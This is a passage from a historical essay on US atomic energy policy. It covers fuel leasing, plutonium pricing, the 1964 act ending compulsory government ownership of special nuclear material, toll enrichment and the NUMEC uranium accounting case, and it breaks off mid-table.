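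The AEC published a domestic price only for the period after June 1962. This was the same $12 it was offering abroad. The AEC planned to extend the guarantee every year so that operators would always know the price at least six years ahead. In the 1964 Act, Congress tied the guarantee to a fixed date.

The domestic price before 1962 was probably based on the value of plutonium for weapons, and was probably higher than $12. The AEC kept that price secret, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been paying American operators the fuel value, which it was advertising to foreign governments.

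By January 1963 companies were planning on a lower plutonium price. For conditions at the time, Benedict and colleagues used a credit of $8 a gram for plutonium nitrate, the solution that reprocessing produces. They put the cost of converting the nitrate to metal at about $1.50 a gram, which made the credit equivalent to about $9.50 a gram for metal, about a fifth below the old price. The International Atomic Energy Agency warned that lower plutonium credits might offset future savings from longer-lasting fuel and cheaper fabrication.

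A single lawful buyer can usually pay a low price, because the seller cannot sell to anyone else. An American operator could not wait for a better offer or keep its plutonium to use as fuel later. It also had no say in whether the AEC valued the plutonium as fuel or as weapons material, and a change in military demand could reduce its income even if nothing changed at the power station.

On the other hand, there was no civilian plutonium market for operators to be shut out of. Without the AEC, a power company in 1960 would have had to pay someone to store a dangerous material with no practical commercial use. Because the AEC promised to buy the plutonium at its fuel value, companies could earn income from it years before any power station could use it routinely. Eisenhower's budget office had worried in 1954 that these purchases would be expensive, which was a fair concern for taxpayers.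 For the operators, the government's monopoly probably did more good than harm in these years.

### A year's fuel account

The yearly cost of leased fuel was:

Fuel cost = (use charge × average value of the uranium) + consumption + fabrication + reprocessing − plutonium credit

Benedict and colleagues calculated these costs for a group of electricity companies, mostly in and around Ohio. They modelled a 461-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, a light-water type, using detailed design data from Westinghouse. It was more than three times as powerful as the 134-megawatt station that Yankee Atomic Electric was to develop under a 1956 contract with the AEC. In one set of calculations, each tonne of uranium produced 20,000 megawatt-days of heat, enough to generate about 150,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram.

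At 80 per cent of full output, such a plant would generate about 3.23 billion kilowatt-hours a year and use up about 21,500 kilograms of fuel, roughly a third of its core. Utilities measured costs in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, so one mill per kilowatt-hour comes to about $3.23 million a year for this plant.

The study reported the total fuel cost and how much that total changed with each price, which is enough to reconstruct the main items. The cost of uranium consumption is what remains after subtracting the other items, so it includes small costs such as spare fuel.

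| Yearly account, leased fuel, January 1963 prices ($ million) | Stainless steel tubes | Zircaloy tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Use charge at 4.75% | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Uranium consumption | 4.03 | 3.09 |
| Fabrication, including financing | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Shipping and reprocessing | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Plutonium credit at $8 a gram | −1.44 | −1.23 |
| Total | 7.04 | 6.78 |
| Total in mills per kilowatt-hour | 2.18 | 2.10 |

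The leased uranium is worth about $20 million on average with steel tubes and $8 million with Zircaloy. Steel absorbs more neutrons, so the reactor needs fuel of higher enrichment to keep running, which costs more.

Rent was a small part of the bill, and the plutonium credit was larger. Each dollar cut from the price per gram of plutonium added about 0.05 mills to the cost of electricity, so the fall from $12 to the equivalent of $9.50 would have cost this plant roughly $400,000 a year.

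Smaller and earlier plants had much higher fuel costs. For a 200-megawatt pressurised-water reactor in 1959, Sargent & Lundy estimated $5.5 million a year, or 3.9 mills per kilowatt-hour, even with rent at 4 per cent and plutonium at $12. One reason is that the firm expected each tonne of fuel to produce only 13,000 megawatt-days of heat, so the operator would have to make and reprocess more fuel for the same amount of electricity.

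What if the company had owned its uranium? Benedict and colleagues repeated the calculation with purchased fuel, using a carrying charge of 12 per cent a year while the utility held the uranium and 6 per cent while it was at the factory. The results, in mills per kilowatt-hour, were:

| Tubes and heat output per tonne | Leased | Purchased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel, 20,000 megawatt-days | 2.18 | 2.64 | 0.46 |
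| Stainless steel, 30,000 megawatt-days | 1.95 | 2.48 | 0.53 |
| Zircaloy, 20,000 megawatt-days | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| Zircaloy, 30,000 megawatt-days | 1.83 | 2.08 | 0.25 |

At the lower output per tonne, leasing saved this plant about $1.5 million a year with steel tubes and $0.6 million with Zircaloy.

### Was the lease a subsidy?

The lease clearly benefited the company, which could use millions of dollars' worth of uranium for less than half of what its own capital would have cost. In the examples with lower output per tonne, the saving reduced fuel costs by 17 per cent for steel-clad fuel and 8 per cent for Zircaloy-clad fuel.

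The saving from leasing wasn't enough to make nuclear power competitive at the end of the 1950s. Sargent & Lundy estimated that electricity from a 300-megawatt pressurised-water reactor would cost 9.6 mills per kilowatt-hour, against 7.0 from a coal station of similar size burning fairly expensive coal. The saving in the MIT study was at most a fifth of that gap. Once the cost of nuclear power came close to that of coal, as the owner of Oyster Creek believed its station's had by 1964, a saving of half a mill might determine which kind of plant a utility built.

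The low rate saved the companies more than it cost the Treasury in interest. A utility's 12 per cent had to cover taxes and a return for shareholders as well as interest. The federal government pays neither taxes nor dividends, and around 1960 it was borrowing long-term at roughly 4 per cent, so the AEC's rent more or less covered the cost of the money tied up in the fuel.

But interest doesn't account for the risk that uranium would lose value. In November 1956 a kilogram enriched to 3 per cent cost $375.50. At the January 1963 prices for natural uranium and separative work, the standard enrichment formula gives about $255, a fall of nearly a third. A company that had bought the 10,000-kilogram batch in 1956 and not used it by 1963 would have lost about $1.2 million. Leasing the batch would have avoided that loss, and the rent would have fallen with the price. The government bore the loss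 as owner, although it had also set the prices in both years.

Lessees had some protection against technical failure too. Under the Japanese lease, the lessee could return material at any time. With a right like that, a company trying out a new type of reactor could send the fuel back if the reactor didn't work, instead of looking for a buyer. The comparison between 4.75 and 12 per cent leaves out both the price risk and the risk of failure, so it understates the benefit of leasing.

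The AEC had reasonable legal grounds for setting a low rent to encourage an industry that Congress wanted. In section 53, Congress told it to consider the cost of the material, but also its energy value, how the licensee would use it, and how far that use would advance peaceful atomic energy. A low rent was also arguably fair, because power companies could not legally own the uranium, and it would have been odd to charge them a private owner's cost of capital for property that stayed with the government.

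These are decent reasons for a low rent in the early years, but weaker reasons for keeping it, because low rent affected how engineers designed reactors. At 20,000 megawatt-days per tonne, steel tubes cost only 0.08 mills per kilowatt-hour more than Zircaloy with leased fuel, but 0.36 mills more with purchased fuel. The lease hid most of the cost disadvantage of steel, which tied up more than twice as much capital in uranium. A designer who looked only at the utility's bill might choose steel for a minor saving elsewhere, and the country would then have to keep far more enriched uranium in use.

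Foreign power companies, unlike American ones, usually had to finance their own uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission charged the same prices abroad as at home, but it generally leased fuel to foreign research reactors and sold it to foreign power reactors.

The subsidy did not depend on government ownership. The AEC could have charged 12 per cent on leased fuel, and leasing would then have saved the companies little. If private ownership had been legal, the government could have lent companies money at 4 per cent to buy fuel. Compulsory government ownership made the subsidy easy to provide and hard to see, because companies had no purchase price on their balance sheets to compare with the lease charge.

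Utilities also had to consider the price of uranium. The AEC's January 1963 schedule assumed that natural uranium concentrate cost $8 a pound. Benedict and colleagues calculated fuel costs if this fell to $4 and enrichment also became somewhat cheaper. A company that bought its uranium at those prices and paid the full 12 per cent would have spent 2.00 mills on fuel with steel tubes and 1.85 with Zircaloy, less than it was paying under the lease.

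## Why the government gave up compulsory ownership, 1961 to 1964

Leasing suited the power companies, but it left the government holding more uranium with every reactor they built. The AEC had to produce the fuel, own it and rent it out, probably for decades. In March 1963 it asked Congress to end compulsory government ownership, and President Johnson signed the change into law in August 1964.

### The bills and the hearings

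Industry, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had discussed private ownership informally for several years before 1963, according to the AEC's annual report for 1964. The AEC's proposal then went to the Senate as S. 1160 and to the House as H.R. 5035. A press release from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1964) described the proposal's two main parts. The first would allow companies to own nuclear fuel during a transition period and require them to own it afterward. The second would allow the AEC to enrich customers' own natural uranium for a fee and return the enriched product to them, an arrangement called toll enrichment.

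Toll enrichment made little sense without private ownership, because a utility would have had to lease back uranium it had already paid for.

A subcommittee held hearings from 30 July to 1 August 1963 and published a record of more than 300 pages, *Private ownership of special nuclear materials* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1963). Robert Wilson, one of the five commissioners, prepared testimony for the AEC. His colleagues "discussed briefly" what he would say and how to answer the committee staff's questions, according to meeting notes in *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1989). On the second day of the hearings, Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, attended a meeting about criticism of the moon programme and spent an hour with President Kennedy and others on the treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

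The committee held hearings on the subject again in June 1964. It had planned three days, but the hearings ran from 9 to 25 June, and *Private ownership of special nuclear materials, 1964* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1964) filled another 475 pages. A revised bill, S. 3075, replaced the AEC's version and reached the Senate with Report 1325, *Amending Atomic energy act of 1954 to provide for private ownership* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1964), dated 5 August. Johnson signed the bill on 26 August.

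The committee changed the AEC's bill after the hearings but kept both of its main ideas. Congress made private ownership optional at first and compulsory for power-reactor fuel after June 1973, and it allowed toll enrichment from 1969.

The new law made private ownership compulsory because the AEC expected most power companies to go on leasing for as long as they could. The AEC told Congress that the law would have no significant financial effect on the government before 1969, because most reactor fuel would probably stay on lease. If the law had only given companies the right to buy their fuel, the government would have kept nearly the same stock of uranium as before.

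### Three or four billion dollars of uranium

The AEC estimated that under the old law, the government's investment in enriched uranium for power reactors might have reached three or four billion dollars by 1980. For comparison, the AEC's net cost of operations in the 1964 financial year, including nuclear weapons, was $2.7 billion.

The estimate assumed that nuclear power would grow very fast. At the average uranium values in the MIT study, $3 billion of uranium would have supplied about 150 reactors of 461 megawatts if their fuel tubes were steel, or 375 if the tubes were Zircaloy. Construction started on three large nuclear stations in 1964: Oyster Creek, San Onofre in California and Connecticut Yankee at Haddam Neck.

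The money would also have been an investment, because the government would have owned the uranium and collected rent on it. At 4.75 per cent a year, $3 billion of fuel would have brought in about $140 million, roughly what the Treasury paid to borrow that much. If the AEC valued the uranium at its published prices, the $3 billion probably also overstated the cash needed, since each price included a charge for enrichment plants that the government had already built.

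A better reason to worry was that the uranium could lose value. If prices had fallen again as they did between 1956 and 1963, the government would have lost almost $1 billion on a $3 billion stock, and the rent did not obviously cover that risk.

Private financing of the fuel was much easier to arrange if the fuel was privately owned. The government could have kept title and got its money back by making each utility deposit the full value of its fuel, but a utility would have struggled to borrow for that deposit because it could not mortgage uranium it did not own.

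### What it would cost the utilities

The AEC conceded that buying fuel would make nuclear electricity slightly more expensive, by about 0.2 to 0.4 mills per kilowatt-hour for most reactors, depending on financing costs. That would have been roughly $650,000 to $1.3 million a year for the 461-megawatt plant in the MIT study. The MIT engineers had found a wider range, from 0.18 mills with Zircaloy tubes to 0.53 with steel. The AEC may have left out the top of that range because utilities paying the full cost of holding uranium would have had good reason to avoid steel.

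The phrase "depending upon financing costs" matters because these costs differed between utilities. A city or a public power district had no shareholders to pay and could usually borrow at lower rates than a private company. If it could borrow at less than 4.75 per cent, owning fuel might have cost it no more than leasing, apart from the risk that the price of fuel would fall. Leasing had protected shareholder-owned companies from the disadvantage of their higher financing costs.

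Some customers still wanted help with fuel costs while Congress was considering the bill. On 31 July 1963, the second day of the first hearings, Chauncey Starr of Atomics International, a reactor manufacturer, told Seaborg that his company would like to build a 200-megawatt prototype. Some utilities were interested, but they would want help with the design and perhaps funding for the first load of fuel, about $16 million. Starr said the outcome might decide whether his company seriously considered building reactors. His account is weak evidence about utilities in general, because the owner of Oyster Creek asked for no AEC money a few months later. But it suggests that the price of a first load could matter a good deal for an unproven design.

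The AEC expected toll enrichment and "the competitive forces of private enterprise" to eliminate the extra cost in the 1970s, presumably because utilities would shop around for uranium instead of accepting the AEC's price. The lower uranium and enrichment prices that the MIT engineers tested would have saved a plant that owned its fuel 0.64 mills with steel tubes and 0.43 mills with Zircaloy. Both savings were larger than the AEC's estimate of the extra cost.

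The AEC's account of the law gave no figure for the saving, however, and cheaper uranium did not depend on private ownership. The AEC had already cut its lease prices several times. Under private ownership, customers risked their own money and could eventually choose their supplier. Private ownership also put the utilities' interests in conflict with those of the mining companies, which were supposed to gain from the same law.

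### A market for the uranium mines

The AEC was the miners' only important customer in the United States, and it had not committed to buy uranium after 31 December 1970. It told Congress that toll enrichment would give the miners "a very important commercial outlet".

By then the AEC was buying uranium more slowly than it had planned. In November 1962 it announced a "stretch-out" programme under which mining companies would postpone deliveries. By the end of 1964 it had changed six contracts and was negotiating over five more. It expected the changes to postpone delivery of about 15,000 tons of uranium oxide due under contract by the end of 1966.

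Power companies could not have replaced that demand quickly. A plant like the one in the MIT study, which used 21,500 kilograms of fuel enriched to 3 per cent each year, would have needed roughly 180 tons of uranium oxide annually. The deliveries the AEC was postponing would have supplied it for about eighty years. The miners therefore needed the same boom in reactor building that the AEC had assumed in its estimate of three or four billion dollars.

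Under the lease, though, even a boom might not have helped the miners much. Utilities ordered enriched uranium from the AEC, which could supply it from stock without buying anything from a mine. With toll enrichment, a utility had to obtain its own natural uranium first. The AEC could have kept buying from the mines after 1970 and leasing out the product, but that would have added to the investment it was trying to avoid. The government had utilities pay for the uranium because the miners needed customers and it wanted to spend less.

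Congress also protected the miners from foreign competition. In *Public Law 88-489* (U.S. Congress, 1964), it barred the AEC from enriching foreign uranium for American reactors to the extent necessary to maintain "a viable domestic uranium industry". This limited the competition that was meant to reduce the utilities' costs, so they would have to pay more if American uranium cost more than foreign uranium.

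The AEC expected toll enrichment to encourage nuclear power abroad and to help American manufacturers sell reactors there, since their designs needed enriched uranium. A foreign utility choosing between an American light-water reactor and one that ran on natural uranium would want to know where its fuel would come from for the next thirty years, and a long-term enrichment contract could give it that assurance.

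### The cuts in weapons production

While the bill was before Congress, the government decided it needed less bomb material. Johnson announced cuts in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium in his State of the Union message on 8 January 1964, and a further cut in enriched uranium in April. The AEC and the Defense Department had studied how much of each material the country would need for weapons and for peaceful uses.

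The AEC decided to close four of its fourteen plutonium-producing reactors. It shut one at Savannah River, South Carolina, in June 1964 and planned to shut the other three at Hanford in Washington state. It also planned to cut electricity use at its enrichment plants by 805 megawatts at Oak Ridge, 375 at Paducah and 1,100 at Portsmouth. These cuts totalled 2,280 megawatts, about 43 per cent of the 5,250 megawatts that the three plants had used in the 1964 financial year. By 1968, output of enriched uranium would be 40 per cent below what the AEC had previously planned.

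The announcement cannot have prompted the AEC's bill, which came ten months earlier. But officials had expected something like it. After a 1962 study, the AEC stepped up its efforts to find other employers for towns that depended on its plants. On 30 June 1963 John Finney reported in the *New York Times* that cuts were under discussion, and Seaborg raised the matter with White House staff. A month later Seaborg met two visitors from Richland, the town next to Hanford, to discuss diversifying its economy.

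The dates offer little support for the idea that the AEC wanted private customers to keep its idle plants busy. Toll enrichment could not begin until January 1969, after the cuts were complete, so it could not have saved the roughly 500 jobs that the AEC expected to eliminate at the three plants. The AEC also did not mention the cuts when it explained the new law. Spare capacity may still have made toll enrichment more attractive as a long-term business, and it certainly meant that civilian customers would not have to compete with the weapons programme for enrichment.

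The cuts probably made the miners' position worse. The AEC said it would keep buying uranium through 1970 under its existing commitments, even though its plants would be enriching much less. Its stock of unenriched uranium would therefore have tended to grow, giving it even less reason to buy more after 1970.

### Was the industry old enough to own its fuel?

Supporters also argued from principle. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The AEC presented the law as part of a wider effort to make atomic energy "less a Government monopoly and more a cooperative partnership". That year it also stopped producing six radioactive isotopes that private firms had begun to sell.

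There was decent evidence that the nuclear industry had matured. The AEC had declassified most of its writing on reactor technology in 1955, private companies had owned reactors for years, and by 1964 at least one utility had chosen a nuclear plant on the basis of cost. Fuel was the largest part of a nuclear power station that a company still could not own.

The AEC still licensed every power reactor as a research and development facility, and had not made the finding of practical value that would have ended direct federal aid for new ones. The government thus considered the industry mature enough to buy its own uranium while still subsidizing its reactors as experimental. These positions were compatible, since new designs might need help long after the industry had learned to finance fuel for the old ones. They also suited both sides, because the AEC could stop accumulating uranium without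 cutting off aid to the companies it was trying to encourage.

### Support for the bill

The AEC reported that it and "industry representatives" had testified and submitted material in support of the bill. Johnson said that the bill had "complete bipartisan support" and would meet "the needs and the desires of private enterprise". Private enterprise here included companies with quite different interests. Mining companies stood to gain customers and manufacturers would gain a selling point abroad, while the utilities would eventually lose a cheap lease.

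A utility could still have had good reasons to accept the bargain. It would get years of notice before it had to buy, and the AEC could raise the rent on leased fuel at any time, so the low rate was never secure. A company that owned its fuel could also sign long contracts with a mine and borrow against the uranium. Whether these benefits were worth 0.2 to 0.4 mills would have depended on how cheaply the company could raise money.

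Organised labour also followed the legislation. Andrew Biemiller, the chief lobbyist of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, had a file on the two original bills, titled *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* and dated 12 June 1964, during the second hearings (Biemiller, 1964). The file's existence does not show which side the federation took. Its members included workers at the AEC's plants, but they had more to fear from the production cuts than from a change in who owned reactor fuel.

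### What became of the defence finding

Congress used a single sentence of the 1964 Act to delete, without comment, its 1954 finding that federal title was "essential to the common defense and security". It also deleted the finding that had based regulation on the government's ownership of the material it let others use.

Congress had not refuted the claim about defence. It had given no reasons for the claim in the 1954 Act, so there was little to refute. Experience had not tested the claim either, because a fair test would have compared private owners of bomb material with private borrowers, and the United States had no private owners.

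Johnson called the rule "no longer appropriate", but the growth of a civilian industry is an odd reason to drop a defence requirement. More reactors meant more plutonium and enriched uranium in private hands, so if government title had protected the country in 1954, it should have become more useful as the industry grew.

The production cuts are a better argument that the rule was out of date. In the 1950s officials thought of reactor fuel as uranium taken from the weapons supply. By 1964 the government was reducing output because it expected to have enough for both weapons and reactors. But a shortage had only justified limiting how much uranium the AEC released, and the President's ceilings could have limited sales as well as leases.

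The wording of the 1964 Act best fits the view that licensing could control nuclear material without government ownership. Congress rewrote the statement of purpose to require government control of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". It added that nothing in the Act reduced the government's existing authority to regulate the material for defence and safety. Johnson likewise said at the signing that the government would keep "the necessary control". Most of that control was already in the 1954 Act, so Congress could give up ownership without first finding a new way to guard uranium.

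The arguments about money and mines applied mainly to low-enriched reactor fuel, but Congress also ended compulsory government ownership of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Private ownership of plutonium did appeal to the government financially, because the AEC would no longer have to buy all the plutonium that power reactors produced once its price guarantee ended in 1970. That was a reason to stop buying plutonium, but it did not show that private companies could own it safely.

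In 1954 the Joint Committee doubted that Congress would let companies own bomb material. By 1964 that political obstacle was gone. The AEC's financial case probably helped remove it, because the agency could tell Congress roughly what continued government ownership would cost, while nobody had ever measured how much it improved security.

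## What the 1964 Act changed and what it kept

The Senate passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 6 August 1964, one day after the Joint Committee's report, and the House followed on 18 August. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) reprints the full text. Only a few lines of the Act end compulsory government ownership, and most of the rest deals with prices, deadlines and the licences that private owners would need.

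### Which fuel the government gave up

Congress repealed section 52 of the 1954 Act, which had made all special nuclear material government property. It also ended the government's existing title to material, but only where the government held that title "solely by virtue of" section 52. This covered, for example, plutonium formed in a private company's reactor, unless a lease or another contract also gave the government title. Uranium that the AEC had enriched in its own plants still belonged to the government, even if a power company was leasing it.

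On 27 August, the government therefore still owned the uranium in utilities' reactors, but the utilities now had the right to buy it. The AEC could sell special nuclear material, lease it, lease it with an option to buy, or give it away. It had to charge all buyers on the same basis, at prices that gave the government "reasonable compensation".

Congress also removed two obstacles to private finance. It deleted the standard term in reactor licences that gave the government ownership of everything a reactor used or produced, and it extended the rules on mortgaging reactors to cover fuel. A company could now pledge its uranium to a lender with the AEC's consent, which would help once it had to finance its own fuel.

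### Owning fuel required a licence

The AEC had always licensed possession, and in 1964 Congress required a licence for ownership as well. Nobody could "acquire, own, possess, receive possession of or title to" special nuclear material without one. Even an investor who bought enriched uranium and left it in somebody else's licensed warehouse would have needed a licence. The AEC could issue a specific licence to one applicant or a general licence covering a class of people.

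The new ban applied regardless of who owned the material. Without it, repealing section 52 would have left a gap in the 1954 ban on unauthorised possession.

Congress made the licensing test a little stricter. It extended the old defence test from distributing material to issuing licences, and added a second ground for refusal, an "unreasonable risk to the health and safety of the public".

Section 20 preserved the government's existing regulatory authority, including its power to control exports through guarantees and safeguards. The section probably added little, since Congress had left the main regulatory powers in force anyway. But it would have made it hard for a company to argue in court that the end of government ownership implied weaker regulation.

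Before 1964, private companies could not export special nuclear material. The Act let them export material they owned if they had a licence and the United States had an agreement for cooperation with the receiving country. They could still produce the material abroad only under such an agreement or with the AEC's specific approval.

### Taking fuel back

Congress replaced government ownership with a power of compulsory purchase. Under the new section 55, the AEC could "take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" any special nuclear material if it thought this necessary to carry out the Atomic Energy Act. Unlike the AEC's powers under section 108, this power did not depend on Congress declaring a war or national emergency. The AEC had to pay just compensation.

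The main difference after 1964 was therefore that the AEC would have to pay for privately owned fuel if it took it. Before then, it could have taken back the leased fuel of the 461-megawatt plant in the MIT study, which contained $8 million to $20 million of uranium, without paying for it. Afterward, it would have owed a private owner roughly that amount. The AEC could afford that unless it wanted the fuel from many reactors at once.

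Congress left two older powers unchanged. Neither section 108 nor the rule on revoked licences is in the U.S. Code's list of sections that the 1964 law amended. When the AEC revoked a licence, it could still "retake" the fuel, even though the government might never have owned it. The revocation rule provided no payment for fuel, so an owner who lost it this way would presumably have claimed compensation under section 55 or the Constitution. The AEC could have taken the fuel before that claim was settled.

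### The deadlines

Congress spread the change over nearly nine years:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Licensed companies could own special nuclear material, and the AEC could sell it to them. |
| 1 January 1969 | The AEC could begin enriching customers' own uranium for a fee. |
| 31 December 1970 | Last day on which the AEC could lease new fuel for a power reactor. |
| 30 June 1973 | Last day on which a power company could keep leased fuel. It then had to buy the fuel or return it. |

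A utility that needed fuel in 1967 could buy or lease it. In 1969 and 1970 it could also supply natural uranium for enrichment. From 1971 it had to buy the fuel or have its own uranium enriched, though until the middle of 1973 it could keep fuel it had already leased.

The last two deadlines applied only to power reactors, whether licensed commercially or for research and development, so a university could keep leasing fuel for a research reactor. Congress told the AEC to write down its criteria for giving material away or waiving the rent, and to consider, among other things, whether the user was a non-profit institution.

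Read literally, the 1964 text allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to supply power companies only by sale after the 1970 deadline, which ruled out toll enrichment. The Commission had assumed from the start that toll enrichment would be allowed, and in 1967 Congress amended the sentence to allow it explicitly.

Congress still used fuel leases as a subsidy under the new policy. In June 1965 it let the AEC waive up to $6,443,000 in rent on fuel for a planned high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It also let the AEC buy the reactor's uranium-233 without following the normal rules on guaranteed prices.

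A company that bought fuel from the AEC could ask the agency to sign a contract to buy back whatever the reactor did not consume. The AEC could pay no more than its selling price on the day it received the material. The contract gave the owner a way to dispose of unwanted uranium, but no protection against another fall in price like the one between 1956 and 1963.

### The end of guaranteed plutonium purchases

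Congress replaced the AEC's rolling guarantee of plutonium prices with a final date. The AEC had to buy plutonium from licensed power companies only if they delivered it before 1 January 1971 and it came from fuel the AEC had sold or leased to them.

Congress also capped the price the AEC could guarantee for plutonium at its estimated value as reactor fuel, even if the government wanted it for weapons.

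In March 1965 the AEC set its price for plutonium at $10 a gram, according to its *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966). It paid only for plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the two isotopes that fission readily in a light-water reactor. If these made up 80 per cent of a batch, the operator would have received $8 for each gram of plutonium in it. The AEC guaranteed that it would buy the plutonium, but it could change the price whenever it revised its charges for enriched uranium.

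The final date for plutonium purchases mattered more than the price. Spent fuel needed months to cool, so fuel still in a reactor in the autumn of 1970 was probably too late to yield plutonium the government would buy. The large stations that companies began building in 1964 would take years to build before they could produce any plutonium, so most of the deliveries would have come from older and smaller reactors. Congress ended the commitment to buy plutonium just as the amounts were about to become large.

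From 1971 a utility owned its plutonium and had to store it, sell it or use it as fuel. The AEC could still buy plutonium, and under section 55 it could ignore the guaranteed price. Congress was more generous with uranium-233, letting the AEC guarantee prices for up to ten years at a time. The first guarantee, $14 a gram, also ran until the end of 1970.

### The President's limits on quantity

For three more years the President continued to decide how much special nuclear material the AEC could distribute. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission gave these figures for the end of 1965:

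| Kilograms | Presidential limit | Promised by the AEC | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235, at home | 200,000 | 110,400 | 15,450 |
| Uranium-235, abroad | 150,000 | 105,000 | 8,850 |
| Plutonium, at home | 207.5 | 115 | 107 |
| Plutonium, abroad | 543 | 527 | 265 |

American users had received less than 8 per cent of the uranium-235 the President had released for them. But the AEC added 36,000 kilograms to its domestic commitments in 1965 alone, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in mid-1968.

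Congress abolished the yearly determination in December 1967, although the President could have raised the limit again, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done. It deleted one sentence from section 41, in a law that was mostly about government towns. The text that Udell reprints contains no explanation for the change. Toll enrichment was due to begin a year later, and limits on how much uranium the AEC could distribute made less sense if customers were going to supply their own.

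The same law allowed the AEC to sell or lease up to 215,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1,500 kilograms of plutonium to Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six western European countries. Both limits were about three times those Congress had set in 1964. Congress also kept a rule that gave the United States the equivalent of a first claim on any material that Euratom owned but had not fully paid for.

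Taken together, the two laws changed the position as follows:

| | Before August 1964 | After the 1964 and 1967 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The government owned all special nuclear material in the country. | Licensed companies could own it. Power companies had to own their reactor fuel after 30 June 1973. |
| Possession | Required an AEC licence. | Required an AEC licence, as did ownership. |
| Price | The AEC set the charges for leased fuel and the price it paid for plutonium. | The AEC also set sale prices and enrichment fees. Its plutonium guarantee ended with 1970. |
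| Output | The AEC ran the only enrichment plants. The President set production and civilian releases each year. | The AEC still ran the only enrichment plants, without the President's yearly determination. |
| Export | Only the government could export, under an agreement for cooperation. | Licensed companies could export too, under the same kind of agreement. |
| Emergency recapture | The AEC could take back its own fuel in a declared war or emergency. | The AEC kept that power and could also requisition private fuel at other times, for compensation. |

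The first row shows where private companies gained most. In the other areas, the AEC kept nearly all its powers and added some new ones. In 1970 a utility could own its uranium, but it still needed the AEC's permission to hold it and the AEC's plants to enrich it.

### Did the utilities wait?

In 1964 the AEC predicted that most power companies would keep leasing their fuel until 1969. The agency also took its time with toll enrichment. It published draft terms in October 1965, more than three years before the service could start, and gave the public ninety days to comment.

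Some buyers began preparing well before 1969. American mining companies sold 19,200 tons of uranium oxide to domestic commercial customers between 1966 and 1970, according to the *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1970* (1971). A utility that meant to lease its fuel had no need for natural uranium, so these customers were presumably planning to have it enriched. They may have bought too much. Reactor construction was running late, and mining companies had committed to deliver 12,300 tons in 1971, when American requirements were projected to be 6,900 tons.

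Once toll enrichment began in January 1969, it became the main way for power companies to contract for enriched uranium. Many companies evidently chose it two years before they had to. In 1970 the AEC earned $70 million from domestic customers and $34 million from foreign ones, for 4 million separative work units in all. At the end of the year it had 20 active contracts with domestic customers and 23 with foreign ones, covering about 81 million units.

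Others kept leasing for as long as the law allowed. The AEC stopped leasing new power reactor fuel on 31 December 1970, the last permitted day, and expected this to increase the number of domestic enrichment contracts in 1971, which suggests that some customers had not yet switched from leasing.

Companies that had leased fuel could become its owners without moving it, through what the AEC called "in situ" toll enrichment. The company gave the AEC natural uranium and paid for enrichment, as if the AEC had just enriched that uranium for it, and in return took title to the fuel it already held. The AEC received $25 million this way in 1970, about a quarter of what domestic customers paid for enrichment that year. At the AEC's charge of $26 a unit, that would have paid for the enrichment in about 220 tonnes of fresh 3 per cent uranium, enough for three or four full cores of the reactor in the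 MIT study.

These companies bought their fuel well before their 1973 deadline, even though leasing had been cheaper than owning in the 1963 calculations. They may have wanted to avoid an increase in the AEC's enrichment charge to $28.70, which was announced in August 1970 and due in February 1971. If the higher charge applied to in situ conversions, a company with a full core of fresh fuel could have saved about $750,000 by converting before the increase. But the MIT engineers expected the same plant, with Zircaloy tubes, to save $600,000 a year by leasing, so avoiding the increase would hardly have justified buying two years early. The glut of uranium may have mattered more, because a utility with a delayed reactor could give the AEC its unused uranium as part of the payment for fuel in a reactor that was already running.

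The government still owned a great deal of uranium. Because of its earlier production cuts, the AEC had a surplus equivalent to about 50,000 tons of uranium oxide at the end of 1970, slightly more than the 47,800 tons American reactors were expected to need over the next four years. The AEC had not yet decided when to sell the surplus, so the mining companies that had hoped for a private market had to wait.

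## Missing uranium at a private plant: did government title protect the material?

In the spring of 1965 the AEC found that a private factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for a large amount of highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) owned the factory, but the government owned the uranium. Congress had legalised private ownership only the year before, and very little material had passed to private owners even by June 1967, according to GAO (1967). Government title, which Congress had called essential to the country's defence in 1954, did not prevent NUMEC from losing track of the uranium.

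### Relying on the uranium's value

When the AEC wrote its first rules for licensees in 1955, it considered telling them how to account for special nuclear material and how to protect it physically. It decided this was unnecessary because the material was expensive, a company that lost any would have to pay for it, and thieves faced criminal penalties. The AEC expected "prudent businessmen" to look after the material for those reasons alone. Its rules dealt mainly with health and safety, and required only basic records of what a company received, held and transferred.

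The AEC was stricter at the plants it owned. It made the contractors who ran those plants follow detailed accounting and security standards, though they generally did not pay for lost uranium because the AEC reimbursed their costs. For licensees, the AEC relied on financial liability instead of those standards.

This could work only if the company was liable. The AEC's standard lease of 1960 made lessees pay for any losses, but NUMEC received most of its uranium under fixed-price contracts for government work. Early contracts of this kind generally did not impose full liability. The AEC did not tell its offices to use uniform terms, similar to those in the lease, until September 1962.

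### How a material balance works

Uranium changes form as it moves through a factory, and some ends up in dust, filters, rags and waste water. Accountants therefore compare what the factory should contain with what it does contain. They add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments, measured waste and the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

Here is an invented balance for a small factory. The last column gives the typical error in each measurement.

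| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Typical error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 0.1 |
| Plus receipts | 100 | 0.5 |
| Minus shipments | 90 | 0.5 |
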